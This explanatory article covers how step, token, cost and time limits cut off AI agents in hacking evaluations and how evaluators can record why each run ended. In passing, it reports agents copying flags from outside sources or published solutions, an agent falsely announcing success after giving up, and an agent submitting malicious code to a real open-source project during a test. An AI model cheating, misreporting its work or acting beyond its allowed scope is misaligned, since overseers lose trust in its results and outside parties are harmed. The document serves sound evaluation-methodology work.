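# How Step, Token and Time Limits Cut Off AI Hacking Tests, and How to Tell a Cut-Off Run from a Lack of Ability

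## What happens when a hacking test stops an agent early

AI companies, government institutes and university groups test how well language models can hack. An evaluator puts a model in an isolated computer environment, gives it a target and a goal, and lets it work without human help. Test software usually ends each attempt when it reaches the evaluator's limit on the number of commands, amount of text, cost or time. An attempt that has not reached the goal by then normally counts as a failure.

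Some of these failures come from models that could not do the task, and some from models that were still making progress when the run ended. Both appear as zero in a table of results. Developers and policymakers use such tables to judge how dangerous a model might be, so an evaluator who cannot tell these failures apart may report a capable model as harmless.

### The agent loop

On its own, a large language model (LLM) only produces text. To operate a computer, it needs software called a scaffold, which runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A model working this way is called an agent. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

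METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, described a typical loop when it tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. The scaffold sends the model a transcript of everything so far, including the task. The model replies with its next action. The scaffold carries it out, adds the action and its result to the transcript, and prompts the model again. Each pass through this loop is a turn, which can contain several tool calls. A tool call is a single command or program that the model asks the scaffold to run.

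*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), a set of hacking tasks from Stanford University, describes the same loop as three operations. At turn t, the agent has a memory m_t, and the environment is in the state s_{t−1} left by the previous turn.

- Act: the model reads m_t and produces a response r_t, which contains an action a_t.
- Execute: the scaffold runs a_t on s_{t−1}, which yields a new state s_t and an observation o_t, the output that the model will see.
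- Update: r_t and o_t go into the memory, which becomes m_{t+1}.

A run starts at turn t = 1 and ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches the maximum number of turns, T. The evaluator chooses T, so it is a property of the test, not of the model or the task. T was 15 when agents worked on the Cybench tasks without hints.

A run is one attempt at one task from a fresh start. A cut-off run is one that a cap ends before the agent has succeeded or stopped by itself.

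Evaluators can also set the cap in tokens, the words and pieces of words that models read and write. A token budget limits the total for a whole run, whereas the context window, which is built into the model, limits how many tokens it can take in at one time. A long run outgrows the window well before it uses up a large budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed up to 50 million tokens for a run on a single hacking puzzle, while the smallest context window among their models held 200,000.

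Early scaffolds handled long transcripts by discarding text. The Cybench agent kept only the task prompt and its last three responses and observations, and METR's scaffold cut out the middle of the transcript. Many newer scaffolds use context compaction, in which the model summarizes the transcript when it gets too long and the run continues from the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered this at 130,000 tokens. AISI's *Compaction*, part of the manual for the institute's Inspect testing software, also lists variants that delete old tool results or trim the history to a set proportion.

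All of these lose information. Anthropic warns that an over-aggressive summary can drop a detail whose importance only becomes clear later. An agent may then fail at turn 200 because it no longer has something it found at turn 20, and raising the cap alone would not fix that.

### Flags and networks

Many hacking tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from human competitions. Each is a self-contained security puzzle whose solution reveals a secret string, the flag. Cybench has 40 of these tasks. The first human team to solve the easiest took 2 minutes, and the first to solve the hardest took 24 hours and 54 minutes. An agent scores 1 if it submits the flag or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands, and 0 otherwise, even if it had nearly finished. A separate mode splits a task into questions and gives partial credit.

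A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network in which the agent must chain many attack steps together. The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, has 32 attack steps, and McFadyen and colleagues score an agent by the share it completes. A cap may therefore leave a run with a middling score instead of a zero, and a reader can mistake that score for the limit of the model's skill. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a "step" is one of the agent's own moves rather than a stage of the attack. The paper limits agents to 150 of these "execution steps" on web tasks and 500 on longer attacks across internal machines.

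*CTFusion* (2026) tests agents in live CTF competitions and on older puzzles. A run ends when the agent submits a correct flag, has spent $3, or decides to stop. The benchmark then records each puzzle as solved or unsolved, so an agent that gave up gets the same result as one that ran out of money.

### Two runs with the same score

In a hypothetical CTF run, an agent spends its first 15 turns examining the files it was given and the service it must attack. By turn 16 it has settled on a wrong explanation of where the weakness lies. It tries several variations of the idea for 30 turns, until a result at turn 46 contradicts it. The agent then returns to its early observations, notices something it had overlooked, works from there and submits the flag at turn 70.

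This run scores 1 with a cap of 100 turns. If the cap is 50, the scaffold stops the run four turns after the agent drops the wrong idea, and the run scores 0, even though the model, the task and the first 50 turns are the same.

In another example run on the same puzzle, also capped at 50 turns, the agent issues a command at turn 6 and gets an error. It keeps issuing the same command and getting the same error until turn 50. This run also scores 0.

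The two transcripts support different conclusions about the model. In the recovering run, the agent dropped a bad idea because of the evidence and had started on a better one, and 20 more turns would have been enough. In the looping run, a cap of 500 turns would have produced only 450 more copies of an error message. The loop is still weak evidence about the skill the puzzle requires, because a fresh run might never have entered it and a scaffold that detected repeated commands might have broken it.

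In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues ran OpenAI models on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level puzzles with a default limit of 10 turns. Agents often found the flag but had no turns left to submit it. The researchers raised the limit to 12, and later to 30.

METR saw agents get stuck in loops when it tried to repair failed runs by hand. It took ten failed GPT-4o runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, replaced the faulty action and let the runs continue. Four succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent repeated the same action, or a slight variation of it, until it reached the token limit. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that hacking agents also sometimes get stuck on one command, and that a higher turn limit does little to help them.

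The invented example simplifies by treating a larger cap as extra turns added to the end of the same run. The size of the cap can also change what happens earlier. For instance, METR's scaffold shortened long command outputs more severely once an agent had used over half its token budget. If METR had doubled the budget, the agent would have seen more of each long output after the original halfway point and might have acted differently.

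### What a zero leaves open

The recovering run and the looping run both score zero, which shows only that the model did not solve the task within this cap. An evaluator usually also wants to know whether the model would have solved the task with a larger cap and everything else unchanged, and whether it could solve the task under any setup, such as with other tools, another scaffold, better instructions or many more attempts.

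A capped score measures only what an agent can do within that cap. McFadyen and colleagues point out that performance at low budgets is relevant to what poorly funded attackers could do, and performance at high budgets to what well-resourced ones could do. But they warn that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget.

Finding out whether a larger cap would have helped requires rerunning the test with one. The transcript of a cut-off run offers hints at most. For example, someone reading the recovering run up to turn 50 could not have known that the agent would find the flag 20 turns later.

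It is harder still to determine whether a model can solve a task under any setup at all. One genuine success shows that it can, but no number of failures shows that it can't, because there is always a setup nobody has tried. On InterCode-CTF, changing the setup made a large difference. With a simple scaffold and 10 turns, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks with one attempt at each, and 43 with ten. Turtayev and colleagues then gave the agent more tools, its full history, a prompt that asked for reasoning before each action, a plan written by the stronger model o1-preview, and 30 turns. It solved 81 tasks with five attempts at each, and still solved 77 when they cut the limit back to 10 turns and changed nothing else.

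The extra turns therefore let the rebuilt agent solve four more tasks, and the other changes account for most of the rise. An evaluator who raised only the cap on the simple scaffold might well have seen a small gain and concluded that GPT-4o had reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues note that when a bigger budget brings little improvement, the reason may be that more computation does not help with the task, or that a turn cap, a timeout or poor context management is holding the agent back.

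### Why evaluators set caps

The most obvious reason to limit runs is cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and under $60 at most. The CTF suite that McFadyen and colleagues used has 71 tasks with five runs of each, or 355 runs. At $10 a run, testing one model with one scaffold would cost about $3,550, and each additional model or scaffold would add the same amount.

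Caps also make scores comparable. If one agent gets 40 turns and another gets 400, it's unclear how much of the difference in their scores comes from the models. For this reason, *CyberPersistBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep their access to a machine after breaking in, allows 40 turns for every attempt. *AgentCyberRange* describes fixed step budgets as a common control in AI evaluation.

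AISI's *Setting Limits*, another part of the Inspect manual, recommends caps because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing, and because some commands hang indefinitely. When a run hits a cap, Inspect stops it and scores the work so far, nearly always as incorrect, without producing an error. Caps end loops, but they also stop agents that are making progress. For their benchmarks outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues added a more selective check, in which a separate model compares the agent's answers and ends the run after three or more equivalent submissions in a row.

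For some years, these blunt limits seemed to matter little. AISI recalls that many earlier models plateaued quickly because they lost track of the system's state, recovered badly from errors and planned poorly over long stretches. A larger budget therefore mostly added expense. METR's results for GPT-4o are consistent with this. On the tasks it completed, the agent often cost about a tenth as much as a human, but its performance improved less than a human's when the budget grew. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 turns to 30 for an agent running the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, its scores on three CTF collections improved, but each further increase in the limit helped less.

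Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) saw a similar pattern in software engineering. In *SWE-agent*, they had an agent running GPT-4 Turbo fix faults in real programs, with a cap of $4 per task. Among the runs that finished within budget, successful ones had a median length of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. The agent submitted its work before the money ran out on 93% of the tasks it solved, compared with 69% of all tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded that a higher cap was unlikely to help much.

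That was a reasonable conclusion for the model they had, but the evidence is incomplete because close to a third of the runs exhausted the budget. A task that needed $6 of work would count as a failure unless the half-finished repair happened to pass. The software submitted whatever edits existed when the budget ran out, so some cut-off runs still counted as solved. In a CTF task, an agent that has not yet found the flag has nothing to submit that could pass. The conclusion also depended on how GPT-4 Turbo behaved over long runs. According to AISI, the assumption that extra budget changes little appears to have become less reliable in hacking tests since November 2025, as newer models make productive use of much larger budgets.

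## Choosing what to limit: turns, tool calls, tokens, money or time

Turns, tool calls, tokens, money and time measure different things. An agent that needs few turns may use many tokens in each, and a cheap run may take many hours. The choice of unit therefore affects which agents get cut off, whatever limit the evaluator sets.

### Turns and tool calls

Turns are easy to count, and a turn cap doesn't change with prices or server speeds. But it favors agents that do more per turn. Under a 40-turn cap, an agent that issues one command per turn can run 40 commands, while an agent that issues five per turn can run 200.

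Real agents differ in how much they do in a single turn. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce known software vulnerabilities from written descriptions, and ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds. In OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, the agent often chained several shell commands in one turn. In EnIGMA and the Cybench agent, two scaffolds built for CTF tasks, it relied more on Python scripts. The agent in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) acts by writing short Python programs, which can contain loops, so a single turn can run dozens of commands.

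A turn cap also doesn't limit how much a model reasons within each turn. Wang and colleagues gave models the same 100 turns with and without extended reasoning, but allowed more output tokens for the reasoning runs, so the amount of computation was not equal. With extended reasoning, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% to 22.0%, while the other models gained only modestly.

A tool-call cap removes part of the advantage of large turns, because it counts each call separately even when several share a turn. It puts agents at a disadvantage if they use many small commands, such as listing a directory, searching for a word or reading part of a file. In the OpenHands runs with GPT-4.1, the agent tried to search for or list files about 30 times per task on average, and about eight of those attempts failed. If each attempt were a separate tool call, a cap of 40 would leave about ten calls for the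 rest of the work. An agent can still get around the cap by joining several commands into one line or script, which the scaffold counts as one call. An agent that checks each result before continuing may therefore score lower than an equally skilled one that works in batches.

The word "turn" does not always mean the same thing. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) defines a turn as one tool call and its output, so its 40-turn limit is a cap on tool calls. Anyone comparing two tests with 40-turn limits has to check how each one defines a turn.

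### How turns become tokens

A token budget more closely reflects the computation a run uses, but a run's total tokens grow faster than its number of turns. The scaffold normally sends the model the whole transcript on every turn, and a budget for total tokens counts that text each time, so text from the first turn of a 100-turn run counts 100 times.

Suppose each turn adds *c* tokens to the transcript, including both the model's response and the output of its tools. The model handles *c* tokens in the first turn, 2*c* in the second and *nc* in turn *n*. The total for *n* turns is

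*T*(*n*) = *c*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *c* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

A task prompt of *p* tokens adds another *pn* tokens, which the figures below leave out. With *c* = 500, 50 turns use about 0.64 million tokens and 250 turns use about 15.7 million, so five times as many turns take about 25 times as many tokens.

The same formula can convert a token budget into a number of turns. For long runs, *n* is roughly the square root of 2*T*/*c*, so a budget of 2.5 million tokens allows about 100 turns. A budget of 50 million is 20 times larger but allows only about 4.5 times as many turns, if the whole transcript fits in the model's context window.

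McFadyen and colleagues measured this conversion on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks that other evaluators had run with caps of 50 to 250 turns. For each of their own runs, they counted the tokens the model had used by the turn where the cap would have applied. They averaged these counts for each model, then took the median across models, which was about 473,000 tokens for the 50-turn cap and about 16 million for the 250-turn cap.

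The measured totals differ by a factor of about 34, somewhat more than the formula's 25 and far more than the 5 that would result if every turn used the same number of tokens. Solving the formula for *c* gives about 370 at 50 turns and 510 at 250, perhaps because later turns added more text. A value of 500 is therefore reasonable for these software tasks. It could be badly wrong for a hacking test in which tools return thousands of tokens at a time, so an evaluator should estimate *c* from a few transcripts of that test.

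Under this formula, agents that reason at length or request long outputs early run out of budget sooner, even if they need few turns. If an agent prints a 10,000-token file in turn 5 of a 100-turn run, the file is counted 96 times. That adds up to 960,000 tokens, over a third of a 2.5-million-token budget. The same file printed in turn 95 would use only 60,000 tokens. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same transcript can use up more of the budget with one model than with another.

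Which tokens the evaluator counts also matters. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning, but some published tests limit only output. If the model writes half of the new text in a 100-turn run with *c* = 500, it produces 25,000 output tokens, while the total is about 2.5 million, or 100 times as many.

### What compaction changes

Compaction keeps the number of tokens used per turn from growing indefinitely. Suppose the scaffold summarizes the transcript whenever it reaches *W* tokens and continues from a summary of *s* tokens. The transcript then grows from *s* to *W* between summaries, so the average turn uses about (*s* + *W*)/2 tokens however long the run has lasted, and total token use grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

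This example uses McFadyen and colleagues' trigger of 130,000 tokens and assumes each summary is 10,000 tokens long. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the transcript first reaches the trigger at turn 260. After that, a turn uses about 70,000 tokens on average. The table below compares the totals, including the tokens used to write the summaries.

| Turns | Tokens if the model re-reads everything | Tokens with compaction |
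|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 million | 0.64 million |
| 100 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| 250 | 15.7 million | 15.7 million |
| 500 | 63 million | 34 million |
| 1,000 | 250 million | 68 million |

The middle column is partly theoretical, since a 1,000-turn transcript would need a context window of 500,000 tokens.

The compaction trigger greatly affects how many turns a token budget allows. In this example, a 50-million-token budget lasts about 730 turns with the trigger at 130,000 tokens and roughly 1,600 with it at 50,000, although the agent loses detail more often at the lower setting. An evaluator who reports the token budget should therefore also report the compaction settings.

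Discarding old text, as the original Cybench agent did, has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues limited the model to 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per turn, so a turn could use at most 8,000 tokens and a 15-turn run at most 120,000.

### Money

A money cap makes the cost of a test easy to plan and lets an evaluator compare agents that divide their work in different ways. But the amount of work it allows depends on the model's price. *CTFusion* gave three models from three companies the same limit of about $3 per attempt. A cheaper model can process more text for that sum, so the results reflect both skill and price. The cap also affects scaffolds differently. EnIGMA explored more and was more likely to run out of money, while D-CIPHER, the other scaffold in the test, more often failed because of technical problems.

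Prices also change over time. If a company halves the price of a model, a rerun with the same spending cap can continue for longer and may score higher, though the model is no better. Without compaction, halving the price allows only about 41% more turns, because later turns cost more.

Caching can matter even more. Many companies store text that a model has recently processed and charge less when the scaffold sends it again. Agents re-send most of their transcript on every turn, so nearly all of their input may qualify. If all text costs $3 per million tokens, with a 90% discount on cached text, and *c* = 500, a $3 cap stops a run after about 62 turns without caching and about 190 turns with it. An evaluator could therefore triple the length of a run under the same cap just by turning on caching. Output usually costs more than input, which changes these numbers, but caching still allows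 longer runs.

Other caps are a poor guide to cost. According to AISI, runs in Irregular's tests with a limit of 1,000 turns cost under $1 on average for easier tasks, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for some harder ones. The costs probably vary this much partly because agents finish the easy tasks early.

### Time

A clock limit counts both the model's response time and the time its commands take to run. Response time depends on the company's servers, which may be slower on a busy day. An agent that takes 20 seconds per turn on a fast server completes 180 turns in an hour, while one that takes 40 seconds per turn on a slow server completes 90. If each turn adds 500 tokens and processes the full transcript so far, the total is about 8.1 million tokens on the fast server and 2.0 million on the slow one, so halving the speed cuts the computation to about a quarter.

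Access limits can also slow a run. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) explains that a user's access key determines how many tokens they can send and receive. An evaluator who runs many agents at once may reach that limit, leaving some agents waiting while their allotted time passes.

Slow tools are a separate problem because some legitimate steps in a hacking test involve starting a long process and waiting for it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues let their agent choose how long to wait before the terminal returned its output. A ten-minute wait may use only one turn and a few hundred tokens, but it uses ten minutes of a time limit. Agents that prefer slow, thorough tools therefore do worse under a time limit than under any of the other limits.

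Time limits are still common outside hacking tests. TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, gives each task between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted this range to between about 1 million and 7.3 million tokens. The conversion depends on how fast their models responded at the time, so another evaluator might get different figures for the same time limits.

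A time limit makes sense when the evaluator wants to measure speed, for example whether an agent can finish before defenders respond. Live CTF competitions also end at a fixed time, so a run has to stop then even if the scaffold's own limits would let it continue.

### When several caps apply

Many tests set more than one cap, and a run stops at the first one it reaches. Under a budget of 50 million tokens and a limit of 50 turns, an agent that adds 500 tokens per turn will use only 0.64 million tokens, or 1.3% of the budget, even when the whole transcript is counted again on each turn. To use the full budget in 50 turns, it would have to add about 39,000 tokens per turn, and its transcript would grow to almost 2 million. A report that mentioned only the token budget would make the test seem far more generous than it was.

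*CodeClash* (2025), a programming contest between models, limits each editing session to 30 turns and $1. Agents almost never reach the cost limit, so turns are the practical constraint. The cost limit is meant to discourage agents from filling their context with entire files. After each step, the scaffold shows the agent how many turns and how much money it has used. An agent with this information may ration its effort, when it might otherwise still be exploring at the end of the run. Evaluators should therefore report whether agents could see the limits.

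The cap that ends a run can also vary by task. *Capture the Flags* (2026) allows 200,000 tokens per run on tasks from Cybench and InterCode-CTF, and limits the InterCode-CTF tasks to 50 messages. If the conversation opens with two messages and each turn adds a response and one tool result, the message limit allows 24 turns. If each turn adds 500 tokens and the budget counts the whole conversation again every turn, 24 turns use 150,000 tokens, so the message limit comes first. On the Cybench tasks, which have no message limit, the same agent gets 27 turns before the token budget stops it. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the token budget comes first on both sets and allows only 19 turns.

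*CyberPersistBench* likewise combines a 40-turn limit with a 160-message limit. If its scaffold stores every tool result as a separate message, an agent that makes more than three tool calls per turn will run out of messages before it runs out of turns. The message limit then disadvantages agents that make many tool calls per turn, which a turn limit favors.

Sometimes runs end before they reach any cap. In the clinical security test, the reference solution takes 6 to 8 steps. Claude finished every run in 3 to 9 turns and GPT-4.1 in 3 to 28, so neither reached the 40-turn limit, and a higher one would not have changed those runs.

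Comparing different scaffolds is harder because each may have its own kind of limit. Wang and colleagues compared four scaffolds, aiming for an average cost of about $2 per task. They gave EnIGMA a $2 budget and the other three a limit of 100 turns, and for some scaffolds they also limited the length of each response. This made the average costs similar, but not the costs of individual runs. EnIGMA had to stop at $2, while another agent could spend more on a difficult task if lower spending on easy tasks kept its average down.

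For most tests, it is clearest to choose one cap as the intended limit and set the rest high enough to catch only malfunctions. Total tokens are usually the best main cap because they account for long turns and long reasoning, and they do not change with prices or server load. Compaction and differences in how models divide text still make tokens an imperfect measure, so the other quantities are worth recording too.

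### Limits inside a run

Some settings restrict an agent without ending the run, and evaluators may not think of them as caps. The most common is a timeout on single commands. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments, which did not include the hacking tasks, the scaffold stopped any tool call that took over 180 seconds and returned an error to the model. The agent could continue, but even with more turns or tokens it could not complete a step that needed four uninterrupted minutes unless it ran the process in the background. The researchers also set a 90-minute timeout on each model response, and they reran any run that hit it instead of counting it as a failure.

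Limits on response length can do more damage. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview often returned nothing when limited to 2,000 output tokens, probably because its reasoning used them up. They raised its limit to 32,768 tokens. Without this change, o1-preview would have appeared much weaker than it was, and a higher turn cap would mainly have produced more empty responses.

A related problem appeared in about a fifth of the OpenHands runs with GPT-4.1 on CyberGym. The agent wrote out very long test inputs character by character when a short expression would have produced the same text. These responses often exceeded the token limit and caused errors when the scaffold tried to read them. This is partly a weakness of the agent, but the limit determined how much that weakness affected the results.

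The context window is a hidden limit in any scaffold that does not shorten the transcript. At 500 tokens per turn, the transcript fills a 200,000-token window at turn 400, when the run has used about 40 million tokens in total. A run with a 50-million-token budget could not use the last 10 million. A single large output can fill the window much earlier, and Wang and colleagues list printing very large files among the common reasons for failure.

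Limits on the number of answers can also end a run early. *Capture the Flags* gives an agent three chances to submit the correct flag, and the run fails after a third wrong answer even if most of the 200,000 tokens remain. This is a sensible rule against guessing, but a larger token budget doesn't help an agent that has used up its submissions.

### Caps in published hacking tests

The table below lists the caps in several hacking tests. The last column converts turns to tokens with the formula above, assuming 500 tokens per turn, except where the source gives token limits. These conversions are rough estimates of what a run could use.

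| Test | Source | Cap on one run | Approximate total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, without hints | Zhang and colleagues | 15 turns | At most 0.12 million |
| Cybench and InterCode-CTF tasks | *Capture the Flags* | 200,000 tokens; also 50 messages on InterCode-CTF | 0.2 million |
| Keeping access after a break-in | *CyberPersistBench* | 40 turns and 160 messages | 0.4 million |
| CyberGym, main test | Wang and colleagues | 100 turns | 2.5 million |
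| Live CTFs and NYU CTF Bench tasks | *CTFusion* | About $3 | Depends on prices |
| AISI's CTF tasks | McFadyen and colleagues | 2.5 to 50 million tokens | 2.5 to 50 million |
| The Last Ones, a cyber range | McFadyen and colleagues | 10 to 100 million tokens | 10 to 100 million |
| Irregular's private tasks | AISI | 1,000 turns | 68 million with compaction |

The largest token budget for The Last Ones is over 800 times the most that a Cybench run could use in 2024. Some of that difference is expected, because a cyber range is a much longer task than a CTF puzzle. But even AISI's budgets for CTF tasks now reach 50 million tokens, more than 400 times the Cybench maximum.

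Studies can set different limits for the same benchmark or agent, so their scores are not directly comparable. Cybench tasks had a limit of 15 turns in the original study and 200,000 tokens in *Capture the Flags*. EnIGMA had a limit of $2 per task in CyberGym and about $3 in *CTFusion*.

Published sources often omit these limits. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study, most of them outside hacking. Of the 61, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit, and 57 gave no turn cap.

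## Recording why each run ended

A published cap doesn't show how many runs reached it, so the evaluator needs a record of how each run ended. Searching the results for errors won't find cut-off runs, because software such as Inspect doesn't treat reaching a cap as an error.

Average success rates also hide these differences, as the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found refusals, faulty tool use and distinctive ways in which models fail.

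### One label for each run

Each run needs a single label for the event that ended it. This list covers most hacking tests:

| Ending | When it applies | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | The agent reached the goal | Whether it worked out the answer or found a published one |
| Cap reached | A limit stopped the run | Which limit, including a full context window |
| Gave up | The agent stopped without claiming success | Its stated reason and the budget left |
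| Wrong answer | The agent stopped after a false claim of success, or used up its submissions | The answer and the number of tries |
| Refused or blocked | The model declined to continue, or a safeguard stopped it | The turn at which this happened |
| Tool or infrastructure failure | A command hung, the scaffold could not read a response, or a server failed | The component at fault |
| Stopped by the evaluator | Staff ended the run by hand | The reason |

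Problems that don't end a run belong in a separate field. If the scaffold fails to read a response at turn 20, but the agent recovers and continues until it reaches a cap at turn 100, the recorded ending is "cap reached" and the error goes in the separate field.

Successful runs need checking too. *CTFusion* reports 71 cases of cheating in the logs of a hacking agent that had web search. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes AI tools that CAISI built to search transcripts for cheating.

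The last row of the table will rarely apply, but it did in 2026, when the AI Security Institute found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The Institute terminated all the evaluation's runs within an hour of the first alert. Those runs were neither failures nor cut-off runs in the usual sense.

### The last sign of progress

The log should also give the turn number and token count at the end of the run and at the last sign of progress. The evaluator has to define progress before reading the transcripts. It might be a completed attack step, a new fact about the target, or a result that rules out an idea, but a new command doesn't count by itself.

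The recovering run and the looping run both had a cap of 50 turns. The recovering agent was still making progress at turn 46, when a result contradicted its wrong idea. The looping agent made no progress after turn 5. If each turn adds 500 tokens and the model re-reads the whole transcript every turn, the recovering run used at most 15% of its tokens after it last made progress, compared with 99% for the looping run.

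This measure can mislead. With a cap of 45 turns, the recovering run would have shown no progress for about 30 turns and looked stuck, although the agent was one turn away from the result that corrected it. A long gap is a reason to read the transcript, but it doesn't prove that more turns would have been useless.

Some tests record progress automatically. McFadyen and colleagues treat each milestone in The Last Ones as a scoring event, which shows how many tokens the agent had used when it last advanced. Most CTF puzzles have no milestones, so evaluators have to judge progress from the transcript. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, noted whether a failed run had at least identified the right weakness. Their agent, CTFAgent, used GPT-4 Turbo to attempt 100 InterCode-CTF tasks. It solved 73 and found the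 weakness in another nine. Those nine are more promising to rerun with a higher limit than the 18 where the agent never found the weakness.

### The endings in CTFusion

*CTFusion* gives an unusually complete count of how runs ended. It covers 3,024 attempts at 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, with a cap of about $3 per attempt. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far behind those of late 2026, so the figures illustrate the method rather than current ability. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the paper gives for each agent's failures.

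| Ending | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 90 (6%) | 68 (4%) | 158 (5%) |
| Reached the cost cap | 793 (55%) | 503 (32%) | 1,296 (43%) |
| Stalled | 291 (20%) | 579 (37%) | 870 (29%) |
| Gave up | 281 (19%) | 419 (27%) | 700 (23%) |
| Total | 1,455 | 1,569 | 3,024 |

EnIGMA and D-CIPHER have similar success rates but need different fixes. More than half of EnIGMA's runs ended because the money ran out, so raising the budget cap could change many of its results and might widen its lead. D-CIPHER's runs most often ended in a stall, where a command never finished. A larger budget wouldn't help those runs, but fixing the stalls might narrow the gap.

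The "stalled" group covers several problems. Some agents opened an interactive program, such as a text editor, that never returned control. Others waited for output that never came, or wrote scripts that ran forever. *CTFusion* attributes these failures to the execution environment rather than the agent's reasoning, but a script with an endless loop is also the agent's mistake. The paper adds that some cryptography scripts ran far longer than their allotted time. A few of those might have finished with more time, which would make them closer to cut-off runs than to technical faults.

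The scheme also defines a fifth status, "unsolved", but gives no count for it, and the counts for the other four already add up to the total. It has no category for refusals, so a model that declined a task would probably be counted as having given up.

These percentages are also shares of attempts. The agents succeeded in 5.2% of attempts but solved 14.4% of puzzles, because each combination of model and agent could try a puzzle up to three times. D-CIPHER had 68 successful attempts and solved 68 puzzles across the three models, which suggests that it stopped retrying a puzzle after solving it. If so, a puzzle solved on the first try adds one success to the table and a puzzle never solved adds three failures, so the table gives extra weight to the puzzles that agents found hardest.

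The cost cap caused a smaller share of failures on the harder puzzles in NYU CTF Bench, which draws on the qualifying and final rounds of a competition. Agents solved 6.5% of attempts at qualifying puzzles and 3.4% at finals puzzles. The cap caused 47% of failures in the qualifying rounds and 43% in the finals, while the share of failures from giving up rose from 23% to 26%. *CTFusion* suggests that agents more often ran out of ideas before reaching the cost cap in the finals.

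### Two other failure breakdowns

Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern with a cap of 30 turns. Reaching that cap was the most common cause of failure on both of their datasets:

| Cause of failure | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reached 30 turns | 23 | 79 |
| Filled the context window | 4 | 28 |
| Gave up | 1 | 67 |

NYU CTF Bench is much harder than InterCode-CTF, and CTFAgent solved only 18 of its 200 tasks. The agent gave up in 37% of its failures there, compared with 4% on InterCode-CTF. The share of failures attributed to limits also depends on how the evaluator counts full context windows. On NYU CTF Bench, 43% of failures reached the turn cap, but 59% reached some kind of limit.

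The table's totals don't quite match the scores. On NYU CTF Bench, it lists 174 of the 182 failures. On InterCode-CTF, it lists 28 failures, although only 27 tasks went unsolved. An evaluator can catch small discrepancies like these by checking that the recorded endings add up to the number of runs.

Ji and colleagues also read the runs that hit the cap and found two main causes. In some runs, interactive commands returned their output in small pieces, so the agent spent many turns reading it. In others, the agent dropped a failed approach and named a better one, but then wrote about irrelevant matters, such as the importance of CTF competitions, instead of trying it. Both kinds of run get the label "cap reached", although more turns would plausibly help an agent that is reading slowly but not one that has stopped working on the task.

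Wang and colleagues report different problems from running GPT-4.1 in OpenHands on CyberGym. About 30% of runs ended early because the agent gave up or wrongly declared success. About 20% had overlong test inputs, which often caused tool-parsing errors. These percentages can't simply be added, because an agent can produce an overlong input, recover and give up later.

One CyberGym transcript shows that giving up can be hard to tell from a false claim of success. At turn 67 of a possible 100, the agent wrote that if its next idea failed, the flaw probably could not be triggered with an input file. The idea failed, and at turn 69 the agent ended the run with a cheerful message that it was all done. Someone who read only that message would record a false claim of success, but the earlier reasoning shows that the agent had given up. Another transcript ends with a tool-parsing error at turn 95,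 so a rule that counted every run of more than 90 turns as cut off would mislabel it.

That problem affects another CyberGym result. Nearly half of the Claude Sonnet 4 runs ended without success between turns 80 and 100, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that 100 turns are enough. Many of these runs presumably hit the cap, but the range also includes any run in which the agent gave up earlier, such as at turn 85. Logging why each run ended would separate the two groups.

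### Repeated answers outside hacking

McFadyen and colleagues found a very different pattern on five benchmarks outside hacking. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and in one version of the test they learned whether each answer was correct. A run then ended when the agent submitted a correct answer, when a separate model judged that the agent kept submitting the same answer, or when the token budget ran out.

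| Benchmark | Solved | Repeated answers | Budget exhausted | Budget exhausted, as a share of unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 39% |
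| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

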